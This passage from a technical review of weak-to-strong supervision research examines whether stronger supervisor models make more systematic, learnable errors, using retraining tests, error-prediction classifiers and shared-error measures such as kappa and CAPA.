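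Measured repeatability also depends on which training stages vary. Keeping one pretrained model per size and changing only the fine-tuning seed would count pretraining variance as repeated error. Repeatability would then be about 86% for Mini and 73% for Large. The trend is the same, but both models' errors look more systematic.

Zhong and colleagues did find some errors of the kind the hypothesis predicts, which larger models make consistently and smaller ones don't. They compared the small and large models' accuracy on each item. As a control, they also compared two mixed groups, each containing half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups has to be chance, so they could use it to estimate how many false discoveries to expect.

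After subtracting these, they concluded that Large was less accurate than Mini on at least 4% of MNLI items. On about 0.9% of items, Mini was nearly always right and Large nearly always wrong. The first author checked a sample of these near-complete reversals mixed with ordinary items, without knowing which were which. The label was clearly correct for 66% of the reversals, compared with 86% of the ordinary items. So larger models acquired some new systematic errors, but near-complete reversals account for less than one percentage point of Large's 16% error rate. Some of those reversals are probably due to wrong labels.

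The main weakness of this evidence is that every run used the same fine-tuning examples. If the choice of examples affects small models more than large ones, the small models' errors are less systematic than the table suggests, and the trend could change. All five models also scored well above chance, so the results provide little evidence about supervisors that can barely do the task. Repeating the experiment with new training samples and a weaker smallest model would address both problems.

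### What happened when researchers resampled answers

Studies of newer and much larger models have mostly resampled answers, because pretraining such models repeatedly is too expensive. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether the failures of highly capable AI would look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of accidents. They measured what they call error-incoherence:

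error-incoherence = variance / (bias + variance)

The value runs from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is inconsistent. For multiple-choice questions, they split cross-entropy into bias and variance using a method that Yang and colleagues had used before. The method first combines a model's sampled answers into an average answer. Bias is the distance from the correct answer to this average, and variance is the typical distance from the average to a single sample.

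To compare sizes, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3, a family of open models that have up to 32 billion parameters and reason in writing before they answer. Each model answered 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten random sets of example questions in the prompt. The researchers then grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty.

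Larger models were more accurate in every group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate throughout, but variance fell much more slowly on the harder questions. As a result, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in Gemma 3, another model family. But larger Llama 3 models did not make less consistent errors on the hardest MMLU questions. In both benchmarks, the length of the reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

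Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the transformers grew larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The models always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points, not from sampling.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data and objected to the metric. Each sampled answer is a single letter, so it is treated as a distribution with almost no probability on the other options. The average answer is a geometric mean, so one sample with near-zero probability for an option sharply lowers that option's average. Almost all the weight therefore ends up on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and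 nearly all of the error is counted as variance, however rare the errors are.

Graham and colleagues illustrated this with invented answers to a three-option question. A model that answers correctly in 8 of 9 samples has an error-incoherence of 1.000. One that gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 samples scores 0.125, and an even three-way split scores 0.940. Over a whole set of questions, the metric is roughly

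error-incoherence ≈ samples that differ from the most common answer / samples that are wrong

They then computed four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more spread out
- how often two samples of the same question disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

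All four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They also fell on GPQA. By these measures, larger models are more consistent even on hard questions.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can vary less overall while a larger share of its remaining error is variable. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to half the questions and is right 80% of the time on the rest, while a large model always gives the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions and is right 95% of the time on the rest.

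| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 60% | 14.5% |
| Samples that differ from the most common answer | 10% | 4.5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Repeatability beyond chance | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Graham and colleagues would find that the large model changes its answer less than half as often as the smaller one, yet its error-incoherence is almost twice as high. After correcting for the error rate, the two models' errors are almost equally systematic.

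The hypothesis is about the kind of errors that remain, so error-incoherence is a more suitable measure than the four alternatives. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less room to vary, and a perfect model would score zero on all four. But Graham and colleagues are right that error-incoherence can rise just because accuracy improves. That could explain the rise on the hardest questions, so I would not count that rise as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

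The result on easy questions is harder to dismiss, because error-incoherence fell as accuracy rose, whereas it usually tends to rise with accuracy. The remaining errors of larger models therefore do seem to repeat more, as the hypothesis predicts. The main alternative explanation is that some answer keys are wrong, which Hägele and colleagues assume does not happen. Checking the answer keys and computing repeatability beyond chance from the existing samples would help settle both points.

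Neither study trained students on the models' answers, and both compared model sizes by resampling fixed models. If a supervisor gives probabilities or its top choice, none of the variation they measured would appear in the student's training labels. Fine-tuning may also change how much a model varies. In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues asked models 175 open-ended questions 20 times each. Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, gave answers that contradicted each other far more than ordinary chat models' answers did. For standard weak-to-strong training, the BERT experiment is therefore more relevant, despite its age and small models, and its results count against the hypothesis.

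## Testing whether the errors follow features of the input

A student can learn a supervisor's error only if some feature of the input predicts it, and a retraining test can't detect whether such a feature exists. A more direct test is to predict the supervisor's mistakes from the inputs. If the hypothesis is right, these predictions should become more accurate as supervisors grow stronger.

### The error-prediction test

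The test uses items that the supervisor labelled but never trained on, and whose true labels the researcher knows. The researcher trains a simple classifier on some of these items to predict the supervisor's label from the true label and features of the input, then tests it on the rest. A baseline predicts the supervisor's label from only the true label and the supervisor's error rate.

A convenient score is log loss, the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the label the supervisor actually chose. Then

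predictability = 1 − (classifier's log loss / baseline's log loss)

The result is 0 if the features add nothing to the baseline, and 1 if they determine every label. The researcher repeats the test for each supervisor size.

Several details can distort the comparison between sizes:

- Some supervisors simply lean toward one answer. The baseline should therefore know the error rate for each true label separately, or this lean will look like a response to the input.
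- Larger supervisors make fewer mistakes, which leaves the classifier fewer examples to learn from. It should train on the same number of wrong labels at every size.
- The classifier has to be simple, because a powerful enough one with enough data could predict every error of any frozen supervisor.
- Running the same test on random label flips shows how much apparent predictability comes from overfitting. The score there should be about 0.

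### A supervisor that only looks like a guesser

Suppose a supervisor is given 10,000 texts, half of them long and half short, and labels every long text true and every short text false. The long texts are slightly more likely to be true.

| | Text is true | Text is false | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, labelled true | 2,600 right | 2,400 wrong | 48% |
| Short, labelled false | 2,400 wrong | 2,600 right | 48% |

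The length of a text determines the supervisor's label, although the supervisor's 52% accuracy alone makes it look like it is guessing. A student can copy the length rule exactly, and would then also be right 52% of the time, however many labels it had. If the supervisor had been guessing with 52% accuracy, a student could in principle average the errors away with a few thousand labels for each kind of text.

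This case seriously threatens the hypothesis because a very weak model could plausibly fail this way. If a model can use only length, this rule is the best it can do. The smallest supervisors in a series could then have the most systematic errors.

The example also shows why the test needs the true label. This supervisor's error rate is 48% for both long and short texts, so length alone doesn't predict where it is wrong. Length and the true label together identify every error, because the supervisor is wrong about long texts that are false and short texts that are true.

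Even when given both length and truth, a linear classifier can miss the pattern if it is trained to predict whether the supervisor's label is wrong. It adds up the separate effects of length and truth, but here neither has an effect on its own. Training it to predict the supervisor's label instead avoids the problem, because that label depends only on length.

Leaving out the true label causes the opposite mistake with accurate supervisors. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time and errs at random on the rest, a good classifier can predict about 90% of the supervisor's labels from the text by working out the right answers. That accuracy doesn't show whether the errors follow features of the input.

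### Named features and the student's own representations

The researcher can choose between two sets of inputs for the classifier, and they answer different questions.

Surface features are properties that a person can name and compute, such as length, negation, or the share of words that two sentences have in common. Researchers use them to test whether the errors follow a known shallow rule. If the score is high, the result is easy to interpret because researchers can see which feature is responsible. But a low score is only weak evidence that the errors are random, since the supervisor may follow a rule that nobody listed.

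The researcher can instead use the student's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing an item. The researcher records these before the student sees any weak labels and trains a linear classifier on them to predict the supervisor's errors. This tests whether the errors follow something this student already encodes, which is closer to the definition of noise-like error. The student has to be the same for every supervisor, and the classifier should train on about as many examples as the student will. A low score still doesn't guarantee that the student will ignore the errors, because fine-tuning can change its representations.

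An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows why this second set matters. They trained linear supervisors on one language model's representations of questions from SciQ, a science dataset, and let each supervisor use only the first *k* numbers in each representation. The student was a linear classifier that could use all the numbers, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. It barely improved on its supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels randomly flipped to the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

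They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. It removed the random errors and kept the ones that followed its own features.

These supervisors were built to be easy to imitate. Real supervisors' errors are probably harder to predict from a student's representations, and the test would measure how much harder at each size.

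### Shallow rules in small models

A shortcut similar to the length rule is well documented in real models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models trained on MNLI, the task from the BERT retraining experiment. They suspected that the models relied on word overlap, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

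The HANS test set contains 30,000 generated sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of them. Four models that scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI nearly always answered "follows". One of them, ESIM, gave that answer on about 99% of the pairs, so its answers were almost perfectly predictable even though its accuracy was about 50%, the same as random guessing.

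However, such errors may be rare in ordinary weak labels. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule among MNLI's 392,702 training examples. A supervisor could therefore always follow the rule and make few visible mistakes on similar data. An error-prediction test on ordinary items would be unlikely to detect the rule, and the student would be equally unlikely to unlearn it.

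The shortcut came largely from the training data. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to it, most of the models did very well on HANS. So a supervisor's errors depend on which shortcuts its fine-tuning examples rule out, as well as on its size. People didn't share the shortcut. Crowdworkers were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% of those where it doesn't. For this rule at least, small models make more systematic errors than humans do.

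*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared different sizes of the same model, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* did not do. The 2022 paper tested base and large versions of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It measured reliance on word overlap as the accuracy on pairs where the rule gives the right answer minus the accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the rule scores 100, and one that ignores it scores about 0.

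The table gives their median results on the word-overlap part of HANS. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of each model's errors that are on examples where the rule is misleading.

| Model and training | Reliance on overlap, base → large | Share of errors where the rule misleads, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one pass through the data | 93.7 → 63.5 | 97% → 89% |
| BERT, six passes | 18.5 → 14.6 | 60% → 65% |
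| RoBERTa, one pass | 89.7 → 18.4 | 99% → 99% |
| RoBERTa, six passes | 21.2 → 4.2 | 92% → 95% |

Larger models relied less on the rule in every row. The same was true in four of six comparisons on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether a text answers a question. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models are better at learning from rare examples, such as the few that contradict the rule.

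The smaller models made more errors of a kind that a student could copy, which counts against the hypothesis. The last column is less clear, because the hypothesis concerns the errors that remain, and after six passes a slightly larger share of the large models' remaining errors fell where the rule misleads. The large models had mostly stopped making other errors on these pairs too. Neither size resembles a supervisor near chance, since all the versions scored above 83% on ordinary MNLI items.

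Training time mattered at least as much as size for BERT. Five more passes over the training data lowered the base model's reliance by 75 points, while accuracy on ordinary items rose by less than one point. If larger supervisors in a series are also trained for longer, comparing them will mix up the effects of size and training time.

Models with similar test scores can also differ greatly in how closely they follow the rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), such models ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on the overlap pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. One supervisor per size is therefore too few for the error-prediction test, as it is for a retraining test.

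A student may improve on a supervisor that relies on a misleading feature. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this situation in a regression model. For example, a supervisor that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts might confuse the animal with the background. The student separates the two better than the supervisor does and needs fewer examples to learn the task.

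In the theory, the student's gain over its supervisor depends on how common atypical items (such as a cow in a desert) are in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If atypical items make up the same share of both datasets, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image datasets supported these results.

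The standard weak-to-strong experiment splits one dataset in two, so the shares are roughly equal and the student is in the favourable case. That may not hold when a person supervises an AI system on unfamiliar material. The error-prediction test should therefore use the same mix of items that the student will train on.

### Patterned errors in a 1B model

In a more recent paper, *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave the models a physical process written as rows of numbers, each row holding the values at 14 points in space at one moment. The main example was an equation for how the components of a metal alloy separate. The models saw 16 rows and had to predict the next 10, without fine-tuning or any explanation of the task.

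The researchers averaged 20 continuations from the same starting state to cancel out most of the sampling randomness. The 1B model's errors grew over the ten rows and kept appearing at the same points in space. The errors of the 3B and 8B models were small and more evenly spread. The smallest model had the clearest pattern, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Bao and colleagues tried to explain the pattern but did not settle on a cause. The errors showed no relation to the size of the predicted values, so a preference for certain numbers is an unlikely explanation. In one example, errors were larger where the values changed little in space and time, but this did not hold for other starting states.

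The location of the errors was predictable within one problem, but none of the features tested predicted errors across problems. This matters for weak supervision because a student trains on many different items and can learn only a pattern that carries over from one to the next. The task also had little in common with labelling, and no student trained on the outputs. I treat the result as a counterexample to the idea that small models' errors must be random, and as weak evidence about trends in supervisors.

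### Errors that concentrate on hard items

Difficulty is also a feature of the input, and almost every supervisor makes more mistakes on hard items. Burns and colleagues call this a natural type of systematic error. Difficulty can raise the predictability score even when there is no rule for a student to copy.

Suppose half of the items are easy and half are hard, and two supervisors make random errors within each half.

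| | Small supervisor | Large supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy items | 45% | 5% |
| Error rate on hard items | 49% | 45% |
| Overall error rate | 47% | 25% |
| Predictability from difficulty | 0.001 | 0.21 |

The large supervisor's errors score as far more systematic, as the hypothesis predicts, but only because that supervisor has mastered the easy items. For both supervisors, the right label is still the most common one in both halves, so a student with enough data could average out all of these errors.

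One way to separate the two cases is to count the errors on items where the classifier predicts that the supervisor is more likely to be wrong than right. This count includes every error in the length example and none in the table above.

The researcher can also control for difficulty directly, which requires measuring it. Burns and colleagues define an item's difficulty as the smallest model size at which models trained on true labels consistently get it right. If the second-smallest of four models gets an item wrong and the other three get it right, the item's difficulty is the size of the third model, because that model and the larger one are both right.

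This ranking becomes circular if the supervisors being tested also define difficulty. An item's difficulty is then above the largest size exactly when the largest supervisor gets it wrong, so difficulty perfectly predicts that supervisor's errors. Many difficulty rankings do not determine whether the smallest supervisor was right. Predictability would therefore tend to rise with size even if the supervisors' errors were random. Separately trained models, ideally from another family, should define the ranking instead.

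Burns and colleagues also measured difficulty by having GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier. GPT-4 tended to judge longer questions harder, although some may be easier for small models because they contain more context. If supervisors' errors do depend on question length, controlling for this measure could hide part of that dependence.

With a suitable ranking, the baseline can include difficulty along with the true label and the error rate. The test is then whether other features predict the supervisor's label among equally difficult items. But controlling for difficulty can remove some of the systematic error. If the ranking comes from a family of small models that all follow the overlap rule, pairs like the doctors and the lawyer would rank as very hard because of that rule. It is therefore best to report predictability with and without the control, together with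 the share of errors on items where the classifier predicts the supervisor will be wrong.

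## Measuring how far supervisors of different sizes share their errors

If features of the input cause a supervisor's errors, other supervisors may respond to the same features and make the same errors. One can test this by training two supervisors of each size, from different model families, on the same task and comparing their errors. If errors become more systematic as supervisors grow stronger, pairs of larger supervisors should share more of their errors than pairs of smaller ones. Retraining a single model shows only whether it repeats its own errors, which could come from a quirk of that model's pretraining.

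### Three ways to count shared errors

Accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so raw agreement would rise with supervisor size even if supervisors shared errors only by chance.

Three measures correct for this in different ways:

- **Excess agreement (κ, or kappa)** is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, chance agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Unrelated errors give a κ of 0, and errors on exactly the same items give a κ of 1.
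- **Joint errors relative to independence** is the share of items that both models get wrong, divided by the product of their error rates. Unrelated errors give a value of 1.
- **Share of errors repeated** is the percentage of one model's errors that the other model also makes.

Suppose two models are each 60% accurate and agree on 70% of yes/no items. On the other 30%, exactly one model is wrong, and since they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 15%. Each model is wrong on 40% of items, so both are wrong on 25%. The table compares this pair with two 90% accurate models that agree on 89% of items.

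| | Two 60% models | Two 90% models |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 70% | 89% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 82% |
| Items both get wrong | 25% | 4.5% |
| Items both would get wrong by chance | 16% | 1% |
| Excess agreement (κ) | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| Joint errors relative to independence | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Share of errors repeated | 62.5% | 45% |

How shared error changes with supervisor strength depends on the measure. From the weaker pair to the stronger one, κ barely changes, joint errors relative to the level expected under independence almost triple, and the share of errors that are repeated falls.

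Two of the three measures have scales that depend on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each 60% accurate can make joint errors at most 2.5 times as often as chance predicts, but two 90% models can make them up to 10 times as often. The share of errors repeated is 40% for two 60% models with unrelated errors, but only 10% for two such 90% models. When both models are equally accurate, κ is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, whatever that accuracy is. It then equals the correlation between the models' errors, and it has the same formula as repeatability beyond chance. κ is therefore the best of the three for following a trend across sizes.

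κ works less well between a small supervisor and a large one. If a 60% model makes every mistake that a 90% model makes, plus many of its own, κ is only 0.29. The share of errors repeated is clearer here, because the small model repeats 100% of the large one's errors and the large model repeats 25% of the small one's.

### More capable models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues built a version of κ that uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

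CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

observed = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*), summed over the answer options *o*

chance = *p̄*₁ × *p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁) × (1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

Here *p*₁(*o*) is the probability that the first model gives to option *o*, *p̄*₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options. The observed term is how often the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. The factor 1/(*k* − 1) comes from assuming that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. On yes/no tasks with hard labels, CAPA equals κ.

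With soft labels, CAPA also depends on how confident the supervisors are. Suppose two supervisors choose the same answer to every yes/no question and are right 60% of the time. If both give their chosen answer a probability of 0.6, CAPA is 0.04. If both give it 0.99, CAPA is 0.96. Their mistakes are the same in both cases, and κ is 1 in both. A rise in CAPA across a supervisor series could therefore be due entirely to the larger supervisors being more confident.

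Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They used two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (11,828 questions after filtering) and 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Comparing only across developers reduces the chance that two models are similar because one derives from the other.

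Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. It also rose within each of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and on most Big-Bench Hard tasks. Greater confidence can't fully explain the rise, because similarity also rose when the researchers used only the models' top choices.

Training on similar data may partly explain the trend, which was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models, which have had only pretraining. For example, the CAPA of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. Supervisors in a weak-to-strong experiment may also all train on the same examples. Giving the two supervisors of each size separate examples would show how much this matters.

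Question difficulty is another possible cause. In the previous section's example, the small supervisor was close to guessing on both easy and hard items, while the large one had mastered the easy items. If each were paired with another supervisor like it, and the two made unrelated errors within each group of items, κ over all items would be only 0.002 for the small pair but 0.21 for the large pair. The large pair would seem to share far more errors only because both supervisors find the same items hard.

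To check whether question difficulty explains most of the similarity between models, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many of the 130 models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in every group, and slightly higher on the hardest questions. This is good evidence that difficulty plays a small role, because otherwise similarity should have dropped sharply among equally difficult questions. But the averages combine models of all strengths, so they don't directly show that similarity rises with capability at a fixed difficulty.

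These models also differ in many ways besides strength, including their age, training data and fine-tuning, so the trend is evidence about models in general. Testing a series of supervisors of different sizes from each of two model families would come closer to isolating the effect of size.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used data from the Hugging Face leaderboard and Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The table gives the main results, with effects in percentage points. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's regressions.

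| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |
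| Both models one standard deviation below average accuracy | −0.4 | −8.3 |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the regression controlled for a shared developer and, on Hugging Face, a shared architecture. Nearly all of the increase on Hugging Face was among models of above-average accuracy. The Hugging Face regression also controlled for the number of parameters, and larger models of the same accuracy agreed only slightly more, by about 0.1 points for each standard deviation of size. If the same holds for supervisors, any change in shared errors across a series would come mostly from their growing accuracy rather than their size.

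*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an earlier analysis of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, also found that every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The median excess was 13 standard deviations. Because the median pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, this amounts to only about 6 percentage points.

This kind of measure is useless for most weak-to-strong experiments because their tasks have only two possible answers. If two supervisors are both wrong on a yes/no item, they have given the same answer, so agreement when both err is always 100%. These tasks can show only whether the supervisors err on the same items, which κ can measure.

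### Evidence from yes/no tasks and small models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, a task that resembles labelling preference data. On 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for such judgments, five small open models were right 66% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time.

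The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.20 for the open models and 0.56 for the three stronger, commercial models. The commercial models also made joint errors at 7.7 times the rate expected by chance. Based on the accuracies and correlations, an open model repeated roughly 47% of another's errors and a commercial model roughly 60%. All three measures rose with strength, as expected under the hypothesis. The commercial models' errors were also more correlated than those of two copies of a smaller judge that differed only in their training seed, which had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

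Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which barely changed the correlations among the strong models on RewardBench. But they measured difficulty by the open models' errors, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong models' errors. That measure is a poor guide to which items are hard for strong models, so adjusting for it could not have changed the correlations much.

Preference training alone may not explain the difference either. When the researchers fine-tuned three open models as judges with reinforcement learning, the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. But the experiment was far smaller than the training of a commercial model.

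Small models can share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unknown quantities. When each model's errors were averaged over repeated answers, two models' errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. This figure is adjusted for extreme values and for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the quantity. Errors were not clearly more similar within model families than between them. The small models were therefore often wrong in the same direction on the same questions, which the simplest version of the hypothesis does not predict.

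### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys can pass for repeated errors in a retraining test, and they also make accurate models look as if they share errors.

Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option. Bradley describes such cases as exceptional, and most questions that models get wrong do have a correct key. But a few faulty keys can change κ substantially when models make few real errors.

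Suppose 5% of the answers in a yes/no dataset's answer key are wrong, and two models' real errors are unrelated. The table shows what a researcher would measure by treating the key as correct.

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Real error rate | 34% | 4% |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 91% |
| Real κ | 0 | 0 |
| Measured κ | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Measured joint errors relative to independence | 1.04 | 6.4 |

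The faulty answer keys alone make shared errors rise steeply as supervisors grow stronger. The measurements for the stronger pair are close to those Hossain and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. This doesn't prove that RewardBench has that many wrong labels, but only a few percent would be enough to explain much of the result.

Flipping 1% to 10% of the labels at random, to test the effect of label errors, raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But this test used the open models, where the calculation above also predicts little effect. Label errors are a greater concern for the strong models. Two strong models that are each 92% accurate on 400 items share only about 20 mistakes, so people could check every one by hand.

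Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and treated people's ratings as the truth. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. But if a person rates a résumé too low, every accurate model will appear to rate it too high. As the models' own errors shrink, these human errors make up more of the measured error, so the correlation rises.

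A researcher can check for faulty keys in a supervisor series by having people who haven't seen the supervisors' labels answer a sample of the items again. The sample should include items that both supervisors got wrong when scored against the key, items that only one got wrong, and items that both got right. The last group matters because when two supervisors agree with a wrong key, their shared error is scored as correct. The researcher can then estimate κ with the corrected answers. Alternatively, the researcher can use a task such as arithmetic, where a program can compute the true answers.

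### Tempting wrong options

On multiple-choice questions, some wrong answers are much more attractive than others. For example, a question about the capital of Australia might have the options Canberra, Sydney, Lima and Oslo. Two models that can't tell these cities apart guess at random, so when both err, they choose the same wrong answer 33% of the time. Two better models can rule out Lima and Oslo because they are not in Australia, so when both err, they both choose Sydney and match 100% of the time.

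Agreement on wrong answers has tripled because the models have more knowledge, even though neither has a new misconception. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers closer to the correct one. CAPA has the same weakness on multiple-choice questions because its chance level assumes all wrong options are equally likely.

According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

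There are several ways to test for tempting options:

- **Compare with other models.** Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, calculated how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincided on each question. They used this as the chance level for the pair they were testing. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more failures than expected, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But the method uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions and wrong keys can still inflate the result.
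- **Change the order of the options.** Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for particular answer letters was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill. When the options moved, the preference stayed with the letter. The pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which is another case of a small model making systematic errors.
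- **Shuffle the wrong answers.** *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. To find the chance level, it randomly reassigned each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference for certain letters. With only 12 shared wrong answers, one comparison fell short of statistical significance.
- **Hide the question.** Bradley showed GPT-4o only the answer options for nine questions, and it still strongly preferred some of them. If models choose the same wrong option without seeing the question, something about the option itself attracts them.

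Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, but that answer can be more tempting on some questions than on others. More models will probably get "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" wrong than "Is Oslo the capital of Australia?" In these tasks, temptation makes some questions harder than others, so the researcher can control for it in the same way as for difficulty.

### Whether a student learns the shared errors

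Suppose the answer key is perfect and two strong supervisors share 40 errors on 1,000 medical questions. If all 40 questions contain a double negative, a student can learn that pattern and make the same error on new questions. If each error is instead an unrelated falsehood about a different drug, κ is the same, but learning one wrong answer doesn't help the student predict the others.

A student can also learn errors that supervisors don't share, as in the first section's film review example, where each training run produced a different rule.

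The error-prediction test from the previous section can separate these cases if the classifier uses the student's representations to predict which items both supervisors get wrong. It would predict the shared errors on double negatives but mostly fail to predict those on drugs. The hypothesis holds only if larger supervisors' shared errors are both more common relative to chance and more predictable from the student's representations.

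However, a student can keep an error that it was already inclined to make, without learning it from the labels. The weak-to-strong experiment by Goel and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They used four supervisors with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion. Before weak-to-strong training, they gave each student a simple classifier and compared the student's errors with the supervisor's. They then trained the students on the weak labels, using a loss that also reinforces the student's own confident predictions.

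The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before this training and 82.5% after it. The supervisors were 79.2% accurate, and students trained on true labels reached 86.3%. The gain in this experiment is the student's improvement over its own starting point, whereas PGR measures improvement over the supervisor.

The researchers also grouped the test items by whether the supervisor and a copy of the student trained on true labels answered them correctly.

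| Supervisor | Student trained on true labels | Accuracy of student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 12% |

When the supervisor was wrong, the student was usually right if it would also have been right when trained on true labels, and almost never right otherwise. Even the 12% may be mostly chance, because fine-tuning on different examples was enough to change about 11% of predictions.

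This suggests another way for stronger supervisors to pass on more of their errors. If their remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that the student would make anyway, the student will correct fewer of them, whether or not they follow a simple pattern. But wrong answer keys could also produce the last row, since an accurate supervisor and an accurate student would both be marked wrong on those items.

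Goel and colleagues found a link between supervisor-student similarity and the student's gain, but this is weaker evidence about supervisor size. Similarity depended mostly on the task and differed little between pairs of models on the same task. A student that starts out badly on a task will probably agree less with its supervisor and also have more room to improve. Their correction for the accuracy gap between the two models reduces this confound but may not remove it.

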